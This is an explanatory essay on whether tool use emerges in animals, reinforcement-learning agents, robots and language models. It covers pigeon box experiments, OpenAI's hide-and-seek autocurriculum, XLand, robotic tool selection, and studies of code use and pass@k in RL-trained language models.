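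That last bird gives a fair idea of what chance would produce. The first three pushed towards the banana from early on, so luck is a poor explanation of their success. But the experiment also greatly weakens the case for treating Köhler's signs as evidence of insight. The pigeons paused, then suddenly went straight to the solution, and Epstein and colleagues could explain each step by what the birds had already learned. Pushing put the box under the banana, and in training the sight of a box under a banana had led to climbing. An animal can thus suddenly combine slowly learned skills into a complete new performance, but it may not do so if it lacks one of them. *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* (Epstein, 1987) describes a later experiment in which a bird also had to open a door to get at the box, and it joined four separate skills.

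One reply is that pigeons solving the problem this way doesn't prove that chimpanzees did. Cook and Fowler (2013) raise a second in *"Insight" in pigeons*, that recombination and understanding are compatible. The pigeons might have joined the parts because they understood what a box is good for. Cook and Fowler first repeated the experiment successfully with two birds, then offered two boxes that were equally familiar as things to push. One had a flat top, and the other had a funnel and metal prongs that made standing on it nearly impossible. A bird that understood the purpose of the box should have chosen the flat one.

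One pigeon, which had solved the original problem, pushed both boxes about equally and never reached the banana. Another reached it in all three of its tests, but in two of them it moved both boxes before climbing onto the flat one. With the flat box alone, it needed only 24 seconds. It could tell the boxes apart, since it quickly learned to push only the useless one when that alone earned food. The sample is tiny, and the birds had practised standing on a different box, so they may not have known what the new tops allowed. Still, the result is evidence against understanding and for Epstein's account. Recombination is enough to produce new tool use, and finding out whether anything more is involved requires a test like the choice between boxes.

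Whether the pigeons' behaviour meets the definition of emergent tool use depends on how finely one divides it. The pigeons were directly rewarded for pushing and for climbing, but not for pushing the box under the banana in order to climb it. Much the same is true of a language-model agent that has learned to write files and run programs separately, and then writes a program to get around an obstacle. It is reasonable to call the combination emergent if one adds that the individual skills were not.

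### Novel to whom?

Epstein (1986), in *Bringing Cognition and Creativity into the Behavioral Laboratory*, suggested that one might decide whether a behaviour is new by looking for new combinations of old behaviours or by judging the product. Either way, one has to say for whom it is new.

A use of a tool can be novel to the designer, to the system, or to the written record. Riding on boxes was novel to Baker and colleagues as designers. Discovery depends on novelty to the system. Baker and colleagues trained the hide-and-seek agents from scratch several times, and each set of agents had to find the uses of boxes and ramps again, even after the researchers had seen them. A use is novel to the written record if nobody had described it in the text on which a language model trained.

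Language models make this last distinction necessary. Suppose an agent cannot install a program it needs, so it chains together three utilities meant for other purposes. Its developers may never have seen this trick, and its reinforcement learning may never have rewarded it, but the model may have been trained on a forum post that described it. Krakauer and colleagues argue that claims of emergence weaken as more of the world's knowledge turns out to be present in language, because training on so much text may in effect program the model to do the task. They add that outsiders usually do not know what the training data contained, and that several abilities once called emergent later proved fragile.

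Searching the training data provides only limited evidence of whether a model learned a use of a tool from text. A match shows only that the model could have learned it there, and a failed search may have missed a paraphrase. A better method is to build a tool that cannot be in the training data, with an invented name and behaviour that no existing program has, and see whether the agent finds a use for it. Even success on this test would not convince everyone. Millière and Buckner (2026) observe in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that some people attribute these models' performance to humanlike capacities and others to shallow pattern matching, and that the dispute comes from deeper disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

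Most claims that tool use is emergent don't require the behavior to be new to the written record. A child who bends a wire into a hook has invented something, even though people have made hooks for thousands of years. But the child probably hasn't read about making hooks, whereas a language model's training data may describe the behavior in question, so it's usually safer to call the model's behavior "unrewarded" or "not specifically trained" than "discovered".

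### A checklist for emergent tool use

Tool use is emergent when an agent learns it without being directly rewarded for it or shown how. Abruptness and surprise are poor evidence of emergence, since directly trained behaviour can also appear suddenly or surprise researchers. Removing the tool tests whether the agent depends on it, and testing whether the behaviour transfers to new situations indicates how much the agent has learned.

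1. *No direct reward.* The agent would have earned as much for the same result without the tool. Hide-and-seek passes. So does the pigeons' combined performance, though not its parts.

2. *No demonstration.* Training contained no examples of this use of the tool, or of one so similar that imitation would explain it. Agents that start from random behaviour pass easily. For a language model, the honest answer is often that nobody knows, unless the tool is newly invented.

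3. *Loss of performance when the tool is removed.* If an agent does just as well without its calculator, the calls may have been decoration. The comparison needs care, because a change of scene can upset an agent in other ways. One of Epstein's pigeons failed to solve the problem during 20 minutes under bright lights meant for filming, although the box was there all along. Once the researchers dimmed the lights, it succeeded in just under four minutes. A dummy that looks like the tool and does not work is therefore a better control than an empty space. It also helps to check that the agent has not found a substitute, in which case its performance may hold up even though it had relied on the original tool.

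4. *Transfer to unfamiliar tools.* An agent that has learned what a tool is good for should cope with a different object that has the same useful property, and should avoid one that lacks it. Results here come in degrees. Cook and Fowler's pigeons managed with a red box they had never pushed before, but they took about eight and ten minutes, compared with two to three minutes for the familiar one. When Baker and colleagues gave their agents five new tasks with the same kinds of object, earlier training in hide-and-seek led to faster learning and better final results on three. Building a shelter around a fixed cylinder was not among them: the hide-and-seek agents learned it slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch.

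## Tool use in agents trained by competition and exploration

Baker and colleagues built a hide-and-seek game to test whether competition could lead agents to use tools without being rewarded for touching them. It did, after a very large number of games. Other researchers have tried to produce tool use by rewarding curiosity, varying the tasks, or starting from models that already contain some knowledge of tools. Much of this work is also relevant to how general the hiders' skill with boxes was.

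### The game

Each round takes place in a simulated physical world with one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps. The walls and rooms change from round to round. Players can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

Agents on the same team get the same reward, +1 or −1 at each time step, and the seekers' reward is always the opposite of the hiders'. Neither team gets a reward during the preparation phase, which takes up the first 40% of the 240 steps, so each team's total for a round is between −144 and +144.

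The only other reward is a penalty of 10 points for straying too far outside an 18-metre square. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early versions of the world had no boundary, and the hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers running the experiment responded by adding outer walls and the penalty.

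### Six strategies

At first the seekers learned to chase and the hiders learned to run away. Once the seekers could chase well, running rarely kept a hider out of sight for long, so hiders did better than average when a box happened to block the seekers' view. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders were using the preparation phase to build shelters out of locked boxes. Training could credit these early moves because the discount factor was 0.998, so a point earned 96 steps later still counted for about 0.83.

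If the hiders completely seal themselves inside a shelter, the seekers lose 144 points whatever they do on the ground. If one seeker climbs a ramp and drops into the shelter halfway through the main phase, the team breaks even. That is 144 points better than usual, so training strongly reinforces the moves that led to it. Before the hiders built shelters, the same climb would have gained the seekers very little, since they could reach the hiders on foot. The seekers took another 75 million rounds to learn to bring ramps to the shelter.

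Locking a ramp uses up preparation time, so it helps only against seekers who climb ramps. Within 10 million rounds of the seekers' discovery, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before they started building. They probably learned this quickly because they could already move and lock boxes, and the same actions work on ramps.

Baker and colleagues did not expect the seekers to learn "box surfing", which appeared after 380 million rounds in total. A seeker drags a box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp onto the box, then grabs the box and pushes itself along, riding it to the shelter. This is worth learning only if the hiders have locked the ramps away from the shelter and left some boxes loose. It also requires a long chain of correct moves before any reward arrives, which may be why it took about 270 million rounds to appear after the hiders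 learned to lock the ramps.

In response, the hiders learned to lock all the spare boxes before building. This only partly worked, and their average reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock everything. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

The reward rule stayed the same throughout, but each new strategy changed which actions earned reward for the other team. In theory an autocurriculum like this could continue indefinitely, but *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) names two limits: the strategies the environment allows and the agents' capacity to learn. Baker and colleagues think the hide-and-seek agents have reached the first limit and that the game probably allows no seventh strategy.

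### What the sequence depended on

The agents learned ramp defence only when trained with large batches. The standard set-up used 64,000 short stretches of play for each update of the weights, and reached ramp defence after 132.3 million rounds and 34 hours, slightly more than the rounded timings above. Halving the batch to 32,000 hardly changed the number of rounds needed, but with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 the agents never reached that stage. The critic, which predicts future reward, also needed information about the entire world, including objects hidden from the players. When the researchers limited it to what each player could see, the agents never got beyond using ramps, given the same amount of computing.

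Variety mattered too. The researchers made the world progressively less random and counted how many of the six stages appeared:

| Players per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 2 |
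| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

Random walls seem to have been especially important. With one hider, one seeker and seven fixed boxes, the agents still went through every stage as long as the walls varied. With one player per team, random starting positions and no walls, hiders only ran away and carried boxes as shields. One plausible explanation is that some layouts are much easier than others. In a room with a single doorway, for example, one well-placed box may be enough to keep the seeker out, and an agent is far more likely to discover that by chance than to build a free-standing fort.

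The agents also learned to use tools in other games with the same objects. In one, seekers earned points by collecting food and hiders lost a point for each one the seekers gained. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the immobile seekers into a corner and wall them in with elongated boxes, which Baker and colleagues describe as completely surprising. This behavior is good evidence that the tool use did not depend on the particular rules of hide-and-seek, though all the games relied on competition.

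### Tool use without an opponent

Intrinsic motivation is another way to get an agent to explore without telling it what to do. The agent receives a reward for novelty or surprise, whether or not it makes progress on any task. The simplest version counts how often the agent has been in each state:

bonus = 0.1 / √N(S)

Here S describes the current situation and N(S) counts how many times the agent has encountered it. The agent earns 0.1 for the first encounter, 0.05 for the fourth and 0.01 for the hundredth, so it does best by moving on to something new.

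A second version rewards prediction error. The agent trains a network to predict something about each situation and earns more when the prediction is bad. Familiar situations become predictable and stop paying. In random network distillation, the variant that Baker and colleagues tested, the thing to predict is the output of a second network f whose weights are random and never change:

bonus = ‖f̂(S) − f(S)‖²

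where f̂ is the network being trained. Because f never changes, the error shrinks as f̂ trains on similar situations, so a large error suggests that the situation is new.

The researchers put intrinsically motivated agents into a world with the same objects and measured how far the boxes moved. When S contained only the boxes' positions on the floor, a single agent moved the boxes a lot. The boxes moved much less when S also included their rotation and velocity, and less still when S was everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe. In this last case, random network distillation did slightly better than counting.

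A likely reason is that a detailed description makes almost every state count as new. The researchers sorted each number into one of 30 bins, which gives 900 possible positions for one box. Adding an angle and two components of velocity would give 24.3 million combinations. An agent can then collect the bonus by making small, pointless changes and has little reason to push a box across the room. Someone therefore has to choose which parts of the world count toward the bonus, and choosing box positions comes close to telling the agent to move boxes. OpenAI also reported that these agents moved objects in a seemingly undirected way, while the hide-and-seek agents built recognisable shelters.

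Baker and colleagues argue from this that competition may scale better than curiosity as worlds become more complex. The comparison supports that for the methods they tried, but it puts curiosity at some disadvantage, because box movement is a crude measure of useful behaviour and the curious agents had no task on which to use what they found. Curiosity can do much better when it supplements a task reward, as *Reasoning and Generalization in RL* showed with a simplified trap-tube task. In the original version for animals, food lies in a transparent tube beside a trap, and the animal has to push it away from the trap with a stick. In the simulated version, the agent moves a tool on a 12-by-12 grid and earns one point if it reaches the food within 50 steps. All five training runs with a curiosity bonus for prediction error solved the task, after about 102,000 episodes on average, while none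 of the five runs without the bonus did.

A designer can also reward an agent for handling the tool. In *Emergence of Different Modes of Tool Use* (Nguyen and Choe, 2020), a simulated arm had to drag an object to the bottom of an arena using a T-shaped, L-shaped or straight tool. The arm received a small reward for reaching the tool, more for grasping it and bringing it to the object, and at least 300 points for finishing. Training took 19,000 episodes, compared with 25 million for the hiders, although the tasks are too different for an exact comparison. The trained arm succeeded in 62% of attempts with the T-shaped tool, 50% with the L-shaped tool and 45% with the straight one.

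Nguyen and Choe rewarded the arm for picking up the tool, so tool use itself was not emergent here, but some of the techniques were. With the straight stick, which has no hook, the arm usually reached well past the object and made a wide sweep to stop it slipping away. It sometimes hit the object as if with a bat, and sometimes threw the stick at it. Nguyen and Choe had not expected these behaviours or rewarded them specifically, but suggest that some of the throws may have happened because the arm was losing its grip.

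### Did the agents learn a general skill?

After training on one layout, the trap-tube agents failed on every variation of it. The variations changed the objects' positions, changed their colours, or gave the tool the appearance of another object, such as the trap. Agents trained on a mixture of all these changes did only somewhat better, solving 24% of new mixed tasks. Animals can be similarly inflexible. Most chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and New Caledonian crows that learned to avoid the trap kept avoiding it after experimenters turned the tube over and made the trap harmless.

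Baker and colleagues used five tests to look for general skills in the hide-and-seek agents. They replaced the trained network's final layer, then compared how the network learned from there with how two others did, one randomly initialised and one trained by count-based curiosity. In the counting test, they froze the trained network and trained only a new output to give the answer.

| Test | What the agent had to do | Result of hide-and-seek training |
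|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity |
| Lock and return | Find and lock a box in a building with six rooms, then go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it had to discover, crossing walls by ramp | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
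| Shelter construction | Surround a cylinder with boxes | Same final result as a random start, reached slightly later |

If the hiders had learned a general ability to build with boxes, they should have done best at shelter construction. OpenAI noted that the hiders could clearly place boxes precisely during hide-and-seek, but could not use this skill elsewhere after a little further training. The researchers suspect that skills were entangled in the network, and that the three successes came from reusing what it had learned about perceiving the world.

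They also repeated the tests with snapshots of the agents from each of the six stages. On lock and return, which relies on memory and navigation, performance rose steadily from the first stage to the last, by 20% in total. On the two building tests, agents that had only learned to run and chase did about as well as agents that had spent hundreds of millions of rounds on boxes and ramps. This is the strongest evidence against a general skill, but it shows only that the skill was hard to reuse, and a different method of further training might have brought out more.

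Within hide-and-seek, the agents were more adaptable and coped with changing layouts. When the researchers raised the number of hiders from three to six, or the number of ramps from two to four, the hiders' reward declined only gradually. Qin and colleagues describe a distinction in animal research between stereotyped tool use, such as an antlion throwing sand at its prey, and flexible tool use, which can occur in many contexts. The hiders fall somewhere between the two, because they varied what they built to suit the room but built well only in the game they were trained on.

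### Training on many tasks

Training an agent on many games could keep its skills from being tied to one. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) took this approach in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. They used XLand, where software generates both the simulated worlds and the goals. A goal combines simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere or being near a yellow one while an opponent is in sight. The agent receives a description of its goal and earns 1 point at each time step when the goal is met.

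The system chose new training tasks according to how well the agent was doing, so that they were neither too hard nor too easy. The best agent of each generation then served as a teacher and a playing partner for the next. In one comparison, performance fell by about 65% when the researchers stopped adapting the tasks. As in an autocurriculum, difficulty in XLand changes during training, but the changes come from a task generator as well as from other players.

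In one test, the final agent had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp leading up to it, a situation that could not occur in training. It searched around and began throwing objects. After roughly five seconds, a slab landed with one end resting on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab in place with a gadget it had been given, then walked up. Its internal prediction of future reward had risen sharply once it faced the slab with the pyramid beyond it.

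The slab may have landed there by luck. Stooke and colleagues say the agent could have been throwing objects to search for a hidden ramp, or from a general habit of disturbing its surroundings when stuck. The agent froze the slab and climbed it, which is better evidence because it suggests that the agent recognised an improvised ramp as something to climb. There is much less evidence that it could plan one. It failed when it needed several ramps to get up several floors, and when it had to bridge a chasm, it fell in and was trapped.

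Broad training made further learning easier. On a set of hand-made tasks, the agent earned 39% of the theoretical maximum with no additional training and 77% after about half an hour of it. An agent trained from scratch for the same time earned 9%, and nothing on most of the tasks. This advantage was much larger than the one from hide-and-seek training, but the tasks used the same controls and kinds of object as XLand, and only some involved tools. The agent also played hide-and-seek reasonably well without having trained on it, though it had trained on other games in which its goal was to see an opponent.

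### Robots

A simulated hider can grab a box with a single action, but a real robot has to pick a tool up, turn it the right way round and keep hold of it when it hits something. In *SimToolReal*, Kedia, Lum and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for this entirely in simulation. They generated many different simple objects, each with a handle and a head, and rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping them and moving them to random positions and angles. Without further training, the policy then controlled a real hand using tools such as hammers, brushes and markers. Over 120 trials on 24 tasks, it made 37% more progress than earlier methods that copied human hand movements or kept a fixed grip.

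The reward did not include hammering or brushing, so the policy learned to handle the tools without training on those uses. In the terms used for animals and children, this is skilled tool use without tool discovery, because the policy did not work out what a hammer is for. For each task, the researchers filmed a person using the tool and gave the robot the path the tool had followed.

Choosing an unfamiliar object for a job is closer to discovery. Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning*, still call the use of tools beyond their intended purpose an open problem. Their robot already knows how to do a task with one tool, say pulling an object closer with a hockey stick, and has to find a substitute:

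1. The language model GPT-5.2 looks at the stick and suggests properties that might matter, such as its length, its thickness or the angle of its blade.
2. Software makes altered copies of the stick, changing one property at a time.
3. The robot tries out the copies in simulation, which shows which properties affect success and what range of values works.
4. It compares the real objects in front of it with these ranges and picks one that fits.

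The researchers scored the method by what share of the objects that worked appeared at the top of its list. It scored 90% for pulling, 40% for scooping sweets from a bowl and 66.7% for choosing something to stand on to reach a high shelf, much as Köhler's chimpanzees did with a crate. GPT-5.2 scored 20%, 0% and 0% when it was only shown the objects and asked to choose. The same model had suggested the properties to test, so the improvement came from the experiments in simulation. Methods that relied on appearance tended to favour objects such as crowbars, which had the right shape but were too heavy for the robot.

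These are small tests with a few objects per task, and language models have improved since GPT-5.2. The robot also had less to discover than a hider did, because its designers told it to look for a substitute and gave it a procedure for finding one.

Other systems make their own tools. *VLMgineer* (2025) uses a model that handles images and text to propose a tool and a way of moving it, then improves both together through repeated variation and selection in simulation. *RobotSmith* (2025) has two such models design and revise a tool, and reports that success on its simulated tasks rose from 2.8% without tools to 50% with them. Both count as tool making, but the researchers asked for a tool from the start.

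### Hide-and-seek again

In *AgentGarten* (October 2026), Chi, Miao and colleagues revisited hide-and-seek with agents already trained on a vast amount of human knowledge. One hider prepares the scene, then one seeker takes over. Each sees only generated video from its own point of view and acts by writing short Python programs. After every five games, the agents review what they did and write lessons that the players in the next round receive.

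The hiders were blocking an entrance with a movable panel by the fourth round, or at most 20 games, compared with about 25 million games in 2019. The seekers were using a ramp to climb over walls by the tenth round, or at most 50 games, compared with about 100 million. In one game, a seeker jumped from the ramp and fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

Chi and colleagues warn against interpreting these figures as a gain in efficiency. The 2019 agents began with random weights and had to learn how objects move, what a barrier does and how to beat an opponent, though they received the exact positions of the objects they could see. The new agents already had general knowledge of barriers and ramps and mainly had to learn to apply it through a camera. They may also have known the winning strategies, since descriptions and videos of the original experiment had been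 on the web for seven years.

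## Tool use in language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model can learn to run programs even when its training rewards only correct answers. In *Agent RL Scaling Law*, Mai, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave base models mathematics problems and let them run Python code. They rewarded the models for correct final answers but not for running code. The "zero" in the method's name, ZeroTIR, means that reinforcement learning starts from the base model without prior fine-tuning. By the end of training, a model with 7 billion parameters used code in 89% of its answers. Mai and colleagues call this code use spontaneous.

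### How a reward for answers teaches a model to run code

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at one problem, the number used in ZeroTIR. Four attempts happen to include a program, and three of these reach the right answer. The other 12 use only text, and three of them are right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 6/16 = 0.375. Each right attempt is then 0.625 above the average, and each wrong one is 0.375 below it. The totals are:

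with code: 3 × 0.625 − 1 × 0.375 = +1.5

without code: 3 × 0.625 − 9 × 0.375 = −1.5

As in hide-and-seek, training reinforces whatever does better than average. Here the attempts with code did better, so the model becomes more likely to write code for similar problems, even though the reward doesn't depend on using code. If text had worked better, training would have made code less likely. Neither effect is possible unless some attempts include code from the start.

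A ZeroTIR attempt goes like this:

1. The model writes text until it gives an answer, ends its response, or writes the marker that conventionally opens a block of Python code (three backquotes and the word "python").
2. If it has written the marker, it goes on to write a program, and generation stops at the closing backquotes.
3. Software outside the model extracts the program and sends it to a separate server, which runs it.
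4. The software inserts the program's output into the text.
5. The model resumes writing with the output in view. It can answer or write another program, up to a limit of 20 in the run that produced the main result.
6. Once the attempt is over, its final answer determines the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights using only the fragments that the model wrote, and skips the inserted output.

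The algorithm skips the output because the model did not choose it. Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, did the same in a very similar system to stop the model from memorising particular outputs, and found that training became much more stable. Mai and colleagues also filtered out problems that the model got right in more than 80% or fewer than 20% of its attempts, because it can learn little from them, as with a badly matched opponent in self-play.

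### How much the code helped

The 7-billion-parameter ZeroTIR model averaged 52.3% on three mathematics tests: the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a difficult American school competition, and MATH-500, a broader set of 500 problems. Mai and colleagues compare this with 39.1% for SimpleRL-Zero, a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning without tools. The comparison is imperfect because SimpleRL-Zero started from a base model specialised in mathematics, while ZeroTIR started from a general one.

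The model ORZ is a closer comparison because it had the same size, algorithm and training problems but no tools. Its average of 36.3% makes the gain from code look even larger, but the average weights each test equally, and each AIME has only 30 problems. ZeroTIR solved 15 more AIME problems than ORZ and 10 fewer MATH-500 problems. Code seems to have helped on hard problems and made little difference on easier ones. ZeroTIR also did better than ORZ on all four other competition sets that Mai and colleagues tried, so the gain on hard problems is unlikely to be luck.

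Access to Python accounts for only part of ZeroTIR's advantage over ORZ. Across all seven tests, ORZ averaged 18.9% and ZeroTIR 31.0%. A third model, trained without running code but allowed to run up to four programs per problem during testing, averaged 22.7%. The advantage was much smaller in models with 32 billion parameters, where ORZ averaged 35.9% and versions of ZeroTIR scored between 34.2% and 39.3%, though with different training problems and a different algorithm.

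The share of answers containing code fell at first and then rose. Mai and colleagues suggest that the model's early programs were poor, so repeated attempts at coding earned little reward. Even at the end of training, more than 90% of the correct answers that used code ran only one program.

### How far "spontaneous" is earned

ZeroTIR passes the first test of emergence, because a correct answer earned the same reward with or without code. It is less clear whether anyone had demonstrated the behaviour. Mai and colleagues provided no examples of tool use and say they did not explicitly instruct the model to use the tool. But the model had already learned to write Python in pre-training, and the marker that triggers the interpreter routinely precedes Python code on the web. The model therefore did not have to discover how to call the tool, because the software ran code that it wrote in the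 usual way.

ToRL gave its models more help, with a prompt that asks them to "integrate natural language reasoning with programs". The share of responses containing code rose from about 40% at the start of training to 80% within 100 steps. Li, Zou and Liu write that several behaviours emerged without explicit instruction, including correcting a program after an error message and checking a written solution by running code. That may be true of error correction and checking, but not of using code in the first place, since the prompt asked for it.

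In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on written solutions to mathematics problems, after replacing the hand calculations in them with programs and their outputs. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding only the final answer. The original model scored 26.7% on AIME 2024. Its score rose to 40.9% after fine-tuning and 67.0% after reinforcement learning. A version that went through both stages using only text reached 40.0%.

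| | ZeroTIR | ToRL | ReTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | General base model, 7 billion parameters | Mathematics base model, 7 billion | Instruction-tuned model, 32 billion |
| Demonstrations of tool use before reinforcement learning | No | No | Yes |
| Prompt asks for code | Not explicitly | Yes | Yes |
| Final share of answers with code | 89% | 83% | About 98% |
| AIME 2024 score | 50.0% | 43.3% | 67.0% |

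In ReTool, the researchers demonstrated code use to the model, so this behavior is not emergent. Reinforcement learning did change how the model used code. Its programs became nearly five times as long and appeared earlier in its solutions, which became about 40% shorter.

A short hint may be enough to make a model use code more often. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) inserted one sentence at the start of the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained mainly on ordinary text. The sentence proposed solving the problem step by step with several Python calls. On 100 problems, this raised the share of answers with code from 50% to 90% without changing any weights. A similar rise during training therefore does not show that the model has acquired a new ability.

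"Spontaneous" therefore reasonably describes how often and when ZeroTIR's model came to use code, but it is an overstatement if it means that the model invented the idea of solving mathematics problems with programs.

### How tool habits change during training

In mathematics, the model only decides whether to use its one tool, but with a command line it can choose among many programs. Training may narrow the range it uses. *CODESCOUT* (Sutawika, Soni and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to find the parts of a large software project that need to change to fix a reported bug. The agents had a standard Unix terminal, and their reward depended on how well the files, modules and functions they named matched the ones programmers had changed.

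At first the 14-billion-parameter agent used various commands, including grep, find, wc and cat. After about 200 training steps it relied almost entirely on ripgrep, which searches quickly through many files, and sed, which can print selected lines. A smaller agent narrowed its range to about five commands. Using fewer commands did not hurt performance, and the larger agent's score for finding the right functions on one benchmark rose from 16 to 40 out of 100.

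The agent had at most four turns per attempt, so settling on a fast, dependable routine probably helped it. Sutawika and colleagues see a practical benefit in this narrowing, since an agent that needs only a few commands can run with less access to the machine. But it is a drawback for anyone who hopes agents will discover new uses for tools, because this agent had almost stopped trying other commands.

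Reinforcement learning can broaden an agent's tool use as well as narrow it. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), training reduced general command-line calls from 22.6% to 13.9% of all tool calls, and the agent relied more on tools built for particular services. In a second software environment, it used more of the tools that each task required. Whether training broadens or narrows tool use seems to depend on the available tools and the demands of the task.

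If exploration is the difficulty, an obvious remedy is to reward tool calls directly. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, tested this on an agent that answers questions about the positions of objects in photographs and can zoom in on part of the image. The agent already knew how to zoom, and did so in about 20% of attempts early in training. The researchers then trained it in several ways:

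| Training | Final share of attempts that used the tool | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | About 2% | 59.2% |
| Same reward, tool prohibited | 0% | 58.1% |
| Extra reward for correct answers that used the tool | 100% | 59.9% |
| Reward for correct answers, with pressure to vary attempts | About 3% | 62.9% |
| Pressure to vary attempts, tool prohibited | 0% | 57.8% |

The extra reward raised tool use to 100% but increased accuracy by less than a point. A correct answer with a useless zoom received a higher reward than the same answer without one, so the extra reward did not encourage well-chosen zooms. The agent zoomed about three times as often as the one trained without the extra reward, but its zooms for a given question overlapped just as much as the other agent's.

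The most accurate agent had almost stopped zooming by the end of training. Kim and colleagues had added a term to its training that kept its choices from becoming too predictable, and the term helped only when the tool was available. They conclude that zooming works like scaffolding, exposing the agent to more visual evidence early in training so that it later does well without the tool. This is plausible, though the one-point differences between the first three agents could come from chance variation between training runs. In any case, how often an agent uses a tool is a poor measure of how much the tool has helped it.

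Other changes to the reward have been no more successful. In ToRL, penalizing programs that failed to run did not improve results, perhaps because it encouraged programs too simple to be useful. Sutawika and colleagues tried rewarding their agents for making several tool calls at once, but performance suffered, so they asked for simultaneous calls in the prompt instead.

### Does reinforcement create abilities or bring them out?

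Unlike the hiders, a language model starts reinforcement learning with a great deal of knowledge. When the training improves its score, the model may have learned to solve new problems or only become more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes.

To separate these possibilities, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

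pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a problem that a model solves in 1% of attempts, pass@1 is 1%, but pass@256 is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. A model that looks hopeless on one attempt may thus be nearly certain to succeed once in 256. Researchers don't know p, so they make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k would include at least one of those:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

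Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For example, if one of 64 attempts is correct, pass@32 is 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The starting models for programming and images had already had some fine-tuning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

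Two invented problems show how this can happen. Suppose training makes a model much better at problem A but causes it to abandon a rare approach that sometimes solves problem B:

| | Success per attempt, A | Success per attempt, B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce good solutions it could already produce, but often reduces the range of problems it can solve. They also found that the base models could plausibly have produced the trained models' solutions. By contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions could add new ways of reasoning.

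Guessing alone is unlikely to explain why a model finds the right answer after many attempts. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind a base model's answers to one set of 25 hard problems it had solved, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. Guessing is also very unlikely to produce a program that passes all its tests. However, pass@k is a poor measure of usefulness. Someone who cannot tell which of 256 answers is right gains nothing from knowing that one of them is, so raising the success rate of a single attempt from 1% to 80% matters even if it creates no new ability.

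These experiments tested single answers, and Yue and colleagues suggested that repeated interaction with an environment might have a greater effect. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with an agent that can search a small collection of texts. They limited both the number of attempts and the number of searches per attempt. The limit on searches matters for questions such as the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so more attempts don't help if each allows only one search.

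With 64 attempts per question and up to five rounds of searching in each attempt, the original model solved 77 of 100 such chained questions and the trained model solved 81. The gap widened with more attempts, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues saw. Both models solved 84 of 100 mathematics problems without a tool, a task that was not part of the training. A third model, fine-tuned on demonstrations for the same training questions, solved 73 of the chained questions.

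The trained model solved five chained questions that the original did not, and the original solved one that the trained model did not. This is weak evidence that training created an ability, because if each of the six questions had been equally likely to favor either model, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. A model may also be able to solve a question that it failed 64 times. If it succeeds in 1% of attempts, it will fail all 64 about 53% of the time. The comparison with the model trained on demonstrations gives stronger evidence. The model trained with rewards solved nine questions that the other did not, and the reverse was true of one question. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time.

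Zhai and colleagues also found that training changed the model's searches little but improved its use of what it found. The trained model favoured strategies that the original model already had. So even where the range of solvable questions seems to grow, the model, like Epstein's pigeons, relies on individual skills it already had. The dispute continues, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

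A model that starts running code may solve new problems without having learned any new skill. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, gave models the first part of a hidden logical formula, along with fresh data, and asked for the next term. A model must work out the effect of every earlier term and cancel it, so longer formulas require more calculation. Without tools, both small and leading models became much less accurate as the formulas grew. Models that wrote and ran a program did not show this collapse. The question contained all the necessary information, so the tool helped by doing the calculation reliably rather than by supplying missing knowledge.

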